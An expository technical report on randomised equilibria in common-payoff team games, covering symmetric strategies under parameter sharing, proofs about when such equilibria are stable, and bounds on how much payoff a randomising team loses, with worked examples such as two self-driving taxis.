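# Randomised equilibria in common-payoff games and the payoff they lose

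## How a team with one shared goal can settle for less than the best

In a common-payoff game, also called an identical-interest game or a team game, every player receives the same payoff in every outcome, so no player can gain at another's expense. Such games model people or machines that act separately towards one goal, such as the staff of a firm or a fleet of robots in a warehouse. A team can still settle into a state where its members choose at random and earn only part of what a coordinated plan would earn, and where no member can raise the payoff by changing its own behaviour alone.

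Economists began to study such games in the 1950s under the name of team theory. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, illustrate the approach with a systems engineer who automates a group of factories. The engineer programs one computer for each manager's post and looks for the programs that together maximise expected output, given that no computer has all the relevant information. They set aside the question of what would induce a real manager to follow the program. Much work on cooperative AI has the same form. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give two examples. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs often learn by trial and error from a common reward. In assistance games, a robot's payoff is by definition that of the human it serves, though the robot still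 has to learn what that payoff is.

### Strategies, expected payoff and equilibrium

In the simplest description of a game, each player simultaneously picks one action from a finite list, and a payoff function $u$ assigns a number to every combination of actions. This description also covers games with several steps, because an "action" can be a complete plan with an instruction for everything the player might see along the way.

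A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A player who uses one draws an action from it independently of the other players' draws. If $s_j(a_j)$ is the probability that player $j$ takes action $a_j$, the team's expected payoff is

$$EU(s) = \sum_{a} u(a) \prod_{j} s_j(a_j),$$

that is, the payoff of each combination of actions weighted by the chance that the separate draws produce it.

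A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no single player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) notes that writers on team decision problems call this condition person-by-person optimality. Each member's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, but the choices may still be poor as a set.

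### Two taxis

Emmons and colleagues use two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, as their running example. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The team scores 2 if the taxis serve different groups, since both trips happen, and 1 if they serve the same group.

| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| Auto drives home | 1 | 2 |
| Auto drives to work | 2 | 1 |

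Let $p$ be the probability that Auto drives to work and $q$ the probability that Mobile does. The taxis serve different groups with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, and doing so adds 1 to a payoff that is otherwise 1, so

$$EU(p,q) = 1 + p + q - 2pq.$$

If both taxis toss fair coins, they split up half the time and earn 1.5 on average. While Mobile keeps tossing, $q = 1/2$, so the terms in $p$ cancel and the expected payoff stays at 1.5 whatever Auto does. Likewise, Mobile can't change the expected payoff while Auto keeps tossing. Tossing fair coins is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although a plan that sends Auto home and Mobile to work would earn 2 every time.

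The team loses half a point because the two draws are independent, not because they are random. If one coin decided for both taxis, with heads sending Auto home and Mobile to work and tails doing the reverse, the choice would be just as random and the team would score 2 on every toss.

The taxis in this game are interchangeable because swapping their names changes no payoff. More generally, two players are interchangeable if some relabelling of the players puts one in the other's place and leaves all payoffs unchanged. In a symmetric profile, interchangeable players all use the same strategy. The symmetric optimum is the best expected payoff that any symmetric profile reaches, and the unrestricted optimum is the best reachable when each player may have its own strategy. For the taxis, a symmetric profile means $p = q$, so the expected payoff becomes $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$.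 The symmetric optimum is thus 1.5 and the unrestricted optimum is 2. A local symmetric optimum is a symmetric profile that need only beat the symmetric profiles close to it.

The inefficiency in this example depends on the taxis being interchangeable. Suppose instead that Auto has a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile only for the home entrance. The expected payoff is then $1 + p - q$. Auto gains from any increase in $p$ and Mobile from any decrease in $q$, whatever the other does, so small improvements by either taxi lead directly to the efficient split.

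When all team members must follow the same rule, randomising is not always best. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots with three actions, a, b and c. The team earns 1 if all ten choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If the robots all randomise in the same way to aim for the larger payoff, they get it less than 40% of the time, even with the best probabilities (one tenth for b and nine tenths for c). The best symmetric profile is therefore for all of them to choose a, which earns only slightly less than the larger payoff.

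### Where to put zero

Machine-learning researchers know the taxi game, with different payoffs, as the XOR game (after the logical operation "exclusive or"). Two players score 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) calculate that two agents who each take the first action with the same probability $\alpha$ score $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on average. This is never more than one half, while the optimum is 1.

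XOR is the taxi game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, so the two games have the same best replies, equilibria and optimal plans. Their efficiency ratios differ, however. This ratio is the expected payoff at an equilibrium divided by the unrestricted optimum, and for the fair coins it is 1.5/2, or three quarters, in the taxi game but only one half in XOR. If $c$ is added to both XOR payoffs, the ratio becomes $(c + 1/2)/(c + 1)$, which is 0.95 at $c = 9$ and approaches 1 as $c$ grows. A statement like "the team loses a quarter of its payoff" is therefore meaningful only if we know what a payoff of zero stands for.

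Ratios of this kind generally have this difficulty, including the price of anarchy, which compares a game's worst equilibrium with its optimum. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, illustrate it with traffic. Drivers must cross a fixed access road before they choose between two parallel routes. The delay on the access road does not affect which route they choose, but adding it to everyone's travel time moves the ratio closer to 1. A modeller can therefore make the equilibrium look as good as desired by lengthening the access road. They propose measuring from a reference state that has a meaning of its own, such as the cost at which a traveller would rather stay at home.

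Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, trace the problem to the standard theory of choice under risk. That theory fixes a player's payoffs only up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant, because neither operation changes any decision. One of their concerns, that different players' units may not be comparable, disappears when all players share a single payoff. A change of unit also cancels out of the ratio, but an added constant still changes it. They count payoff as a surplus over a baseline outcome in which the players obtain nothing.

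In *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) use ratios only for quantities that are never negative and that measure something concrete, such as money or delay. Where payoffs express only a preference between outcomes, they think it more fitting to say simply that a better outcome exists.

Following the surplus idea, zero from here on is the payoff when the team achieves none of what the payoff measures. On this scale, the taxis do reach three quarters of the optimum, because one group is still served when both taxis make the same trip. The XOR players reach one half, because they get nothing when they clash. Where a result depends on a different zero, that zero appears with the figure.

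Putting zero at the lowest payoff in the game would be simpler, but the ratio would then depend on outcomes that never happen. Suppose each taxi could also drive into the river, and the team scored −10 whenever either did. Neither would, and the fair coins would still be an equilibrium, but their ratio measured from the lowest payoff would rise from 0.5 to about 0.96. Another option is to report the difference between optimum and equilibrium, which is 0.5 in both the taxi game and XOR. This difference stays the same when all payoffs shift by the same amount, but it changes with the unit, so it is little use for comparing different games.

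### The best plan is always an equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma is the textbook case of an inefficient equilibrium, and its players have conflicting interests. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version, each player has a cost of 4 at the only equilibrium but would have a cost of 2 if both cooperated. The players do not cooperate because each could reduce their own cost further by defecting while the other cooperates.

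In a common-payoff game, conflicting interests never force the team to accept less than the best. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who developed team theory, pointed out in 1972 that the unrestricted optimum of such a game is always a Nash equilibrium, an observation that Emmons and colleagues call obvious. If one player could gain by switching away from the optimum, every player would gain, and the common payoff would rise above its maximum, which is impossible. So once the players have adopted the optimal plan, none of them has a reason to leave it.

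A Nash equilibrium need not be optimal for the team, as the two coins show. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) shows that every Nash equilibrium is optimal for the team if the members share one cost function that is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) in all their choices taken together, over a suitable range. In the taxi game, the payoff is a straight line in each taxi's own probability, so a taxi that examines only its own options finds nothing wrong. Over both probabilities together, the payoff surface is a saddle with the fair coins in the middle, and the payoff rises when the two taxis change their probabilities in opposite directions.

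### Why agents end up with the same strategy

With a table of four payoffs, the obvious advice is to send Auto home and Mobile to work. Often no one can give this advice, because all the agents receive the same strategy.

The simplest reason is that the members of a team are often copies of one another. A manufacturer that builds thousands of identical robots will usually load the same software on all of them, and an online service may run many instances of one program. In machine learning, agents may already be copies during training. Under parameter sharing, the developer trains one policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, and every agent runs a copy of it. This pools the agents' experience and leaves far fewer parameters to train. Fu and colleagues noted in 2022 that most methods that adjust policies directly by gradient steps shared parameters, and Patil, Malegaonkar and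 Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, still describe full sharing as the standard choice for teams of agents of the same kind. Even a planner who computes strategies without learning may consider only symmetric ones, because this exponentially reduces the number of joint strategies.

Planners sometimes have to write a plan before they know who will fill which role. Legislators do this, as do programmers of a household robot that will work in a home they have never seen. Emmons and colleagues borrow the term "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls for such cases. If every agent is equally likely to find itself in any given situation, the agents are interchangeable when the plan is written, even if they later turn out to have different abilities and work in asymmetric surroundings. Treaties and laws may also explicitly require equal treatment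 for all parties.

Agents that share a strategy need not behave identically, because a strategy is a rule for responding to observations. Two taxis running the same program will go to different places if the program sends each one to the nearer group and they start from opposite ends of town. The restriction to a shared strategy lowers the team's payoff when the agents' observations don't distinguish them. Patil and colleagues state formally that equal observations fed into one policy yield equal action probabilities, so any difference in behaviour must come from something other than the policy. In the XOR game, a shared policy that never randomises makes both agents choose the same action, which guarantees a payoff of 0. If each agent tosses a coin instead, the expected payoff rises to one half. For identical copies with no other means of telling themselves apart, the randomised equilibrium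 is the best available response to the restriction, and it would be unfair to call it an error of reasoning.

The loss can be far larger in bigger teams. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an even number $n$ of agents who earn 1 if the first half all take one action and the second half all take the other, and 0 otherwise. The best shared policy is again a fair coin, and it earns $2/2^n$ of the optimum, which is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten.

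### Four meanings of "stable"

Whether such an equilibrium lasts depends on what might disturb it, and writers on the subject use "stable" in at least four senses.

- A profile is stable against one player's deviation if no player can raise the payoff by changing its own strategy, by however much, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.
- It is stable against small symmetric changes if no nearby profile in which interchangeable players still share a strategy pays more, which makes it a local symmetric optimum.
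- It is stable against small joint deviations if no nearby profile pays more even when several players change at once, possibly in different directions.
- It is stable under a given learning rule if players who adjust their strategies by that rule return to it after a small disturbance.

The fair coins in the taxi game meet the first two conditions but fail the third. If Auto drives to work with probability 0.6 and Mobile with probability 0.4, the expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. The change doesn't have to be deliberate on both sides, because once one taxi becomes more likely to drive to work than home, even by accident, the other strictly prefers to drive home.

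Another version of the game from Emmons and colleagues separates the first two conditions. Both groups are now so large that each needs both taxis, so the team scores 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 when they split up. If each taxi flips a fair coin, the expected score is 0.5, and again neither taxi can improve on this alone. But if both choose the same place with probability 0.6, the expected score rises to 0.52. Flipping fair coins is therefore a Nash equilibrium but also the worst symmetric profile. Emmons and colleagues prove that the reverse, a local symmetric optimum that is not a Nash equilibrium, cannot occur in any common-payoff game.

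Whether a profile meets the fourth condition can depend on how the players adapt. Under the replicator dynamics, an action's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. If both taxis come from a single population that follows this rule and more than half of it drives to work, driving home has the higher payoff, so the shares return to fifty-fifty. Two taxis that learn separate policies are not pulled back in this way. Fu and colleagues show that in the XOR game, separate policies trained by gradient steps can learn an optimal split, which a shared policy cannot represent.

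## Proofs about when a randomised equilibrium is stable

Tossing fair coins is the best that the two taxis can do with a shared strategy, and it is also a Nash equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every common-payoff game with finitely many players and actions, if no nearby symmetric profile has a higher payoff, then no single player can gain by changing its own strategy, however large the change. They also prove that, except in games with certain exact ties, several players can always improve on a randomised symmetric optimum by making small changes to their strategies together.

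### From a local symmetric optimum to a Nash equilibrium

The proof of the first theorem assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Suppose that $k$ interchangeable players all use the same strategy in a profile $s$, that $s$ is a local symmetric optimum, and that player 1, one of the $k$, could nevertheless gain by changing alone. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so if any change helps player 1, then switching to some single action $a$ does. Call the gain from that switch $g$:

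$$g = EU(a, s_{-1}) - EU(s) > 0,$$

where $s_{-1}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except player 1.

Now let all $k$ players change a little in the same way. Each of them, independently, plays $a$ with a small probability $p$ and otherwise follows its old strategy. The new profile $s^p$ is still symmetric and lies close to $s$. Its expected payoff splits up according to how many players switch to $a$:

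$$EU(s^p) = (1-p)^k\,EU(s) + kp(1-p)^{k-1}\,[EU(s)+g] + R(p).$$

If nobody switches, the team's payoff is unchanged. If exactly one player switches, the team gains $g$, whichever player it is. The proof uses interchangeability here, since some relabelling puts any of the $k$ players in player 1's place without changing the payoffs. The remainder $R(p)$ covers the cases where two or more players switch, which could be very bad for the team.

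These cases are rare, however. The probability that two or more players switch is at most $k(k-1)p^2/2$. If $D$ is the gap between the highest and the lowest payoff in the game, then

$$EU(s^p) - EU(s) \;\ge\; kp(1-p)^{k-1}g \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)p^2D.$$

Making $p$ ten times smaller makes the first term about ten times smaller and the second a hundred times smaller. So for small enough $p$ the right-hand side is positive, and a symmetric profile close to $s$ has a higher payoff than $s$. This contradicts the assumption that $s$ is a local symmetric optimum.

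With ten players, $D = 1$ and $g = 0.01$, a shift of $p = 0.01$ is too large for the argument to guarantee a gain, because the benefit is about 0.0009 and the harm could be as large as 0.0045. At $p = 0.001$ the benefit is about 0.0001 and the harm is at most 0.000045, so the team is certain to gain.

The same calculation shows that, as $p$ rises from zero, the team's payoff initially changes at the rate $kg$. At a symmetric Nash equilibrium no action has a positive $g$, so this rate is never positive. The converse of the theorem fails because a payoff that starts out flat can still curve upwards. In the version of the taxi game where each group needs both taxis, the expected payoff is $1/2 + 2x^2$ if each taxi drives to work with probability $1/2 + x$. This payoff is flat at $x = 0$ but rises on both sides.

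The theorem is more useful where the best shared strategy is hard to guess. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two robots reach a resource that only one can use. Each robot values the resource at 6 if its need is high and at 4 if its need is low. Both levels are equally likely, and each robot observes only its own. A robot can act cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it.

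The best plan that both robots can share is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability $p = 1/6$ when need is high. For a robot with high need, being aggressive gives the team $6 - 3p$ and being cautious gives it 5.5. These are equal at $p = 1/6$, as the theorem requires. Emmons and colleagues report a team payoff of 4.28 for this plan, but the payoffs they state give $5 + p/2 - 3p^2/2$, which is about 5.04 at $p = 1/6$. If only the first robot is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, the team gets 5.25.

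The theorem doesn't require all interchangeable players to share one strategy. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two at the neighbouring corners. The team gets 2 for each corner whose guests can reach both food and drink, 1 if they can reach only drink, and 0 if they can't reach drink. The total depends only on how many butlers hold drink, so swapping any two butlers doesn't change it.

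If all four butlers must share a strategy, the best shared strategy is to hold drink with probability $2 - \sqrt{2}$, about 0.59, which earns 1.66 per group. If only opposite butlers must share a strategy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and every group earns the full 2. By the theorem, both profiles are Nash equilibria. A designer who requires less sharing than the game's symmetry allows can therefore get a better equilibrium.

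### What the first theorem assumes

The proof relies mainly on the common payoff, because in the one-switch term an action that is better for the player who switches is better for the whole team. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the players don't share a payoff, a lone defector gains at the other player's expense, so mutual cooperation can be the best symmetric profile and still not be an equilibrium.

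The players' payoffs don't have to be identical. *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, notes that weighted potential games have the same best replies as common-payoff games. In a weighted potential game, when a player changes its own strategy, the change in its payoff equals the change in a single function, the potential, multiplied by a positive factor specific to that player. The theorem then applies to local symmetric optima of the potential.

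These may be poor outcomes for the players. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) gives two games with the same potential and the same two deterministic equilibria. In the first game, the equilibrium with the higher potential pays each player 3 and the other pays 0. In the second, the equilibrium with the higher potential pays each player 0 and the other pays 1.

The proof also requires that players can move an arbitrarily small probability onto a single action. Emmons and colleagues note that many learned policies can't do this. For example, a robot arm that samples its force from a bell curve can shift or widen the curve, but it can't add a small chance of one distant force and leave the rest unchanged. They leave such policies to future work.

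Suppose that a developer has trained one policy for all agents and that training has reached a local optimum among shared mixed strategies. The theorem implies that the developer can't raise the payoff by dropping the sharing and training one agent further while the others stay fixed. Raising it requires changing at least two agents. This assumes that training did reach such an optimum, which may be impossible to check in practice.

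The result extends to several competing teams, such as rival taxi companies, where the members of each team share a common payoff. With the other teams' strategies fixed, each team plays a common-payoff game. If every team is at a local symmetric optimum given the other teams' strategies, no player can gain by deviating alone.

### Errors in the payoffs or in the strategies

Real payoffs differ from modelled ones, and training stops before it reaches an exact optimum. Emmons and colleagues show that in both cases the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the error.

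Suppose each player's true payoffs differ from the modelled ones by at most $\epsilon$. Then the expected payoff of any action is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the difference between the expected payoffs of two actions is off by at most $2\epsilon$. So at a local symmetric optimum of the modelled game, no player in the true game can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by deviating alone. The errors may differ from player to player, so the bound also holds for team members whose interests diverge slightly.

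Now suppose that the payoffs are right but the players' strategies are slightly off. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the actual profile and a local symmetric optimum, that is, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two profiles give to any event. Then no player can gain more than

$$4\,\delta\,\max|u|$$

by deviating alone. The reason is that a change of $\delta$ in what the others do changes the expected payoff of a fixed action by at most $2\delta\max|u|$, and a deviation involves a comparison of two actions. If the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\nu$, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the bound is $2\sqrt{2\nu}\,\max|u|$.

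The bound for strategy errors can be loose. If both taxis drive to work with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, the chance that both do so is 0.3025 instead of 0.25, so $\delta$ is 0.0525. With a largest payoff of 2, the bound is 0.42, but a taxi that switches to driving home raises the expected payoff by only 0.055, from 1.495 to 1.55. Part of the looseness comes from where the payoff scale puts zero. Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff doesn't change any gains, but it reduces the largest absolute payoff to 0.5 and the bound to 0.105.

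Both bounds limit what one player can gain, but not what the team loses if several players act on small gains together. Suppose each taxi receives a private bonus of 0.001 for driving to work. Fair coins are still very nearly an equilibrium, since neither taxi can gain more than 0.0005 alone. But if both respond to the bonus at once, both drive to work, and the shared payoff drops from 1.5 to 1.

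### Small joint deviations

To see what happens near the fair coins, let Auto drive to work with probability $1/2 + x$ and Mobile with probability $1/2 + y$. The expected payoff is then

$$EU = 1.5 - 2xy.$$

If the taxis shift together, so that $x = y$, the payoff is $1.5 - 2x^2$ and the coins are a maximum. If they shift in opposite directions, so that $x = -y$, the payoff is $1.5 + 2x^2$ and the coins are a minimum. If only one shifts, $xy = 0$ and the payoff stays at $1.5$. Two taxis that are required to share a strategy can only shift together, so for them the coins are a maximum.

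Something similar happens in larger games. Each term of the expected payoff contains exactly one probability from each player, so the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. Its second derivatives with respect to any one player's probabilities are therefore zero. These include every diagonal entry of the matrix of second derivatives, so the matrix's trace (the sum of those entries) is zero. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along the matrix's principal directions. So if the payoff curves downwards along one of these directions, it must curve upwards along another.

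This curvature matters at a randomised equilibrium because the slope there is zero. Each player is indifferent between the actions it uses, so shifting a little probability among them does not change the payoff to first order.

When swapping any two players leaves the game unchanged, a direction that raises the payoff is easy to find. Let $v$ be a small shift of probability among the actions in use, and let $c$ be the change in payoff when exactly two players make this shift. By symmetry, $c$ is the same for every pair. If all $n$ players shift by $v$, the payoff changes by about $\frac{1}{2}n(n-1)c$. This can't be positive at a local symmetric optimum, so $c$ is zero or negative. If one player shifts by $v$ and another by $-v$, the payoff changes by exactly $-c$. So whenever $c$ is negative, two players can raise the payoff by shifting in opposite directions. For the taxis, $c$ is $-2x^2$.

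If $c$ is zero for every possible shift, second derivatives don't determine whether the equilibrium is stable. Emmons and colleagues' general proof covers this case too, but it has to exclude some games with ties.

### Ties and the general proof

They call a deterministic equilibrium degenerate if at least two players each have another action that would do just as well. They call a randomised equilibrium degenerate if every combination of actions the players might take in it gives the same payoff, as when a player picks at random between two buttons that do the same thing. A game is degenerate if it has at least one degenerate equilibrium.

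They prove in their second theorem that, in a non-degenerate common-payoff game, a local optimum among symmetric profiles is also a local optimum among all profiles if and only if it is deterministic.

The proof for randomised optima uses the smallest group of players who can change the expected payoff by each fixing on one action they already use. At a Nash equilibrium, no single player can do this, and perhaps no two players can either. Let $m$ be the largest number such that no group of up to $m$ players can do it. Non-degeneracy guarantees that $m$ is smaller than the number of players, so such a group exists.

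So some group of $m+1$ players does matter ($m = 1$ for the taxis), and it has a combination of actions that raises the payoff by $h > 0$. Let each of these players shift a small probability $\epsilon$ towards its action in that combination. If fewer than $m+1$ of them switch, the expected payoff is unchanged. With probability $\epsilon^{m+1}$ they all switch, and the team gains $h$. The expected payoff therefore rises by $\epsilon^{m+1}h$, which is positive however small $\epsilon$ is.

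For deterministic optima, the proof resembles that of the first theorem. Non-degeneracy means that every player, with at most one exception, strictly loses by deviating alone. Suppose the players deviate with small probabilities $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \ldots$. Any benefit from a joint deviation by players $i$ and $j$ is weighted by about $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$. At least one of them loses by deviating alone, and that loss is weighted by about $\epsilon_i$ or $\epsilon_j$, which is far larger. Small joint deviations therefore lower the payoff.

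This settles the case of the ten robots that all choose action a for a payoff of 1. If just one robot switches from a, the payoff falls to 0. The profile is therefore stable against all small joint deviations, although a large one, to one b and nine c's, would raise the payoff slightly.

Emmons and colleagues use a two-player game to show why the theorem has to exclude ties. Each player chooses a, b or c. The team earns 1 whenever at least one player chooses a. If neither does, it earns −10 when their choices match and $1+\epsilon$, slightly more than 1, when they differ.

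If both players must use the same strategy, any use of b or c risks a payoff of −10, so their best strategy is always to choose a. This strategy is deterministic, but every action pays 1 against a player who chooses a, so both players are indifferent between their actions. If the row player moves a small probability $h$ to b and the column player moves the same probability to c, the payoff rises to $1 + \epsilon h^2$. They don't risk the −10 payoff because they have moved to different actions.

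Ties of this kind have probability zero when every payoff is an independent draw from a continuous range, but they are common in designed tasks. One example is the game in which the first half of the agents must all take one action and the second half the other. With four agents, all taking the same action earns 0, and no single switch changes that, so the game is degenerate. The conclusion about its fair coins still holds, because the proof for randomised optima requires only that the equilibrium in question be non-degenerate. With fair coins, an agent's choice does matter whenever the other three agents' choices fit the required pattern.

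### A game in which every player has to move

The theorem shows that a better profile exists nearby, but not how many players must move to reach it or how much they gain. An extreme example, constructed for this report, shows how hard it can be for the team to detect an improvement. An even number $n$ of players each choose "0" or "1". The team earns 1 if an odd number of players choose "1", and 0 otherwise. With two players this is the XOR game.

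Let player $i$ choose "1" with probability $1/2 + x_i$. To find the expected payoff, give each player a score of −1 for choosing "1" and +1 for choosing "0". The product of all the scores is −1 exactly when an odd number of players choose "1". The players choose independently, so the expected product is the product of the expected scores, each of which is $-2x_i$. Since $n$ is even, the minus signs cancel, and

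$$EU = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2^{\,n-1}x_1x_2\cdots x_n.$$

If all players share a strategy, every $x_i$ equals the same $x$, and the payoff is $1/2 - 2^{n-1}x^n$. Because $n$ is even, this is highest at $x = 0$, where every player flips a fair coin. The best symmetric payoff is therefore $1/2$. If players can use different strategies, the best payoff is 1, which the team gets when one player chooses "1" and all the others choose "0".

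If even one player tosses a fair coin, the product contains a zero and the payoff is one half. The payoff stays at one half even if the other $n-1$ players coordinate perfectly, because the remaining coin makes odd and even equally likely. So no group of fewer than $n$ players can improve on the fair coins by a change of any size.

The game is non-degenerate, so the theorem applies, with $m = n-1$. If all players shift by 0.1, an odd number of them downwards and the rest upwards, the payoff rises by $\frac{1}{2}(0.2)^n$. This gain is 0.02 for two players, 0.0008 for four and about 0.00000005 for ten. With four or more players, all second derivatives at the fair coins are zero, so a curvature test shows a flat surface. A developer who retrained the agents one at a time or in pairs would find no improvement. Yet once $n-1$ players have each chosen a definite action, the last one can raise the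 payoff from one half to 1 by choosing correctly.

### Stability judged from incentives alone

Milchtaich, an economist, has developed a notion of stability that covers joint deviations without requiring the players to agree on them. Suppose the players move one at a time from a profile $y$ to another profile $x$ close to it, and each player's own move changes that player's payoff by some amount. Milchtaich calls $y$ stable if the sum of these changes, averaged over all possible orders of moves, is negative for every such $x$. He calls this stability "static" because it depends only on the players' incentives and assumes nothing about how they respond to them.

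Milchtaich (2020), in *Static Stability in Games*, states two strong assumptions behind the definition. Changes in different players' payoffs must be comparable, and moves that lower the mover's payoff must be possible, though less likely than others. A common payoff satisfies the first assumption. It also makes the order of moves irrelevant, because the changes along any path add up to the payoff at $x$ minus the payoff at $y$. A profile of a common-payoff game is therefore stable in Milchtaich's sense exactly when it is a strict local maximum, meaning that its payoff is higher than that of every other profile nearby.

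So the test compares the same payoffs as a test for small joint deviations, although the players never move together. If Auto alone shifts away from the fair coin, the payoff stays the same, so Auto is indifferent to moving first. Mobile can later raise the payoff by shifting the other way.

A randomised equilibrium can never be a strict local maximum, because a player can shift probability between actions it already uses without changing the payoff. Milchtaich finds that when a finite game allows mixed strategies, the stable profiles are exactly the strict equilibria, in which each player's strategy is its only best reply. This result also covers degenerate games, but it classes a randomised equilibrium as unstable even if nearby profiles only match its payoff. Emmons and colleagues require only that no nearby profile has a higher payoff, which Milchtaich calls weak stability. Their theorem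 is therefore stronger for non-degenerate games, where it shows that a randomised optimum isn't even weakly stable.

Strict equilibria can also be inefficient. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two players earn 3 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action earns a third of the optimum and is stable against every small deviation. To leave it, the players must go through outcomes with lower payoffs, since the first player's switch lowers the team's payoff from 1 to 0 before the second player's switch raises it to 3. A team that randomises like the taxis can leave its equilibrium gradually without ever earning less than it does now, so in this respect its inefficiency is easier to escape.

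Milchtaich has a separate definition of stability for symmetric games, which applies to a strategy instead of a profile and considers only what happens when all players move to the same alternative. *Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2017) shows that in a symmetric common-payoff game, a strategy is stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the payoff that results when every player uses it. Under this definition, the taxis' fair coin is stable. The fair coin in the game where each group needs both taxis is a strict local minimum, which Milchtaich calls definitely unstable.

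For two players, the strategies that are stable in this sense are the evolutionarily stable ones. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it does better than any alternative that few enough members of a population have adopted. With more than two players, Milchtaich's condition is stricter than evolutionary stability.

Which definition applies depends on whether anything distinguishes the players. In Milchtaich's example from biology, two equally large males compete for a vacant territory. If nothing distinguishes them, only their shared strategy matters. If one arrived first, both may behave differently, even though arriving first affects neither the value of the territory nor their strength in a fight. Similarly, giving two taxis different serial numbers doesn't change any payoff, but software that reads the numbers can send the taxis different ways.

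### The team as one forgetful agent

When players are indistinguishable, a team that shares a strategy has the same decision problem as a single agent with a poor memory. Suppose a driver has to make two trips, one home and one to work, but forgets the first trip as soon as it is over. The driver can't tell the two departures apart, and so drives to work with the same probability $p$ each time. If doing both trips is worth 2 and doing the same one twice is worth 1, the expected payoff is $1 + 2p(1-p)$, as for the two taxis, and the best plan is again to flip a fair coin.

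The driver must toss the coin again at each departure, because a driver who tossed it once in advance and followed the result both times would always repeat the same trip and earn 1. Randomising once over complete plans is equivalent to randomising separately at each decision for players who remember everything they have seen and done, but not for players who forget.

Emmons and colleagues say their first theorem resembles earlier results on such agents, perhaps most closely those in a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Emmons and colleagues describe that paper as finding a kind of equilibrium among the "multi-selves" of one decision maker, the versions of the agent that act at different moments without being able to tell which moment it is. In the driver's case, if the coin decides one departure, no choice at the other improves the expected result. Emmons and colleagues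 consider their theorem more general than the published results on single agents.

The analogy doesn't hold for joint deviations. A team moves away from fair coins when its members shift their probabilities in opposite directions, but the driver can't favour work on the first trip and home on the second without knowing which trip is which. A forgetful driver therefore can't do better than a fair coin. A note on the dashboard reading "already been to work" would let the driver treat the trips differently and complete both every time.

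## Proofs about how much payoff is lost

The forgetful driver and the two taxis both earn 1.5 where a coordinated plan would earn 2. Teams can lose anywhere from almost nothing to nearly everything by randomising, depending mostly on how many players have to act differently and whether partial success earns any payoff.

### Two players with two actions

Suppose two interchangeable players each choose X or Y. The team earns $c$ if they choose differently, $a$ if both choose X and $b$ if both choose Y, where $a$ and $b$ are both below $c$. If each player chooses X with probability $p$, the team falls short of $c$ only when the choices match:

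$$c - EU = (c-a)\,p^2 + (c-b)(1-p)^2.$$

This shortfall is smallest at $p = (c-b)/(2c-a-b)$, where it equals

$$\frac{(c-a)(c-b)}{2c-a-b}.$$

For the taxis, $a = b = 1$ and $c = 2$, which gives the familiar loss of one half.

If one kind of clash is less harmful than the other, the players favour the action that leads to it. Suppose two taxis that both drive home still earn 1.8, while two that both drive to work earn nothing. The best shared strategy is then to drive home with probability 10/11, and the team loses 2/11, or about 0.18. The loss can never exceed the payoff lost in the less harmful clash (0.2 here), because both players could always choose the action that leads to that clash. It is also never less than half that amount, and it is exactly half when the two clashes are equally bad.

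The formula depends only on differences between payoffs, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss. If no payoff is negative, a clash can lower the payoff by at most $c$, so the loss is at most $c/2$. Two players with two actions can therefore always find a shared strategy that earns at least half the optimum.

### More players

With $n$ players, much depends on what the team has to achieve. Consider three tasks in which a coordinated team always earns 1.

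In the first, $n$ players face $n$ jobs, and the team earns 1 only if every job gets done, so all the players must choose different jobs. If each player picks a job uniformly at random, this happens with probability

$$\frac{n!}{n^n},$$

because $n!$ of the $n^n$ equally likely combinations assign every player a different job. No other shared strategy does better. For large $n$ this probability is close to $\sqrt{2\pi n}\,e^{-n}$, so each additional player cuts it to a little over a third of its previous value.

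Suppose now that the team's payoff is the fraction of jobs done. Uniform choice is again the best shared strategy. All $n$ players miss a given job with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, so the expected payoff is $1-(1-1/n)^n$. As $n$ grows, this falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63.

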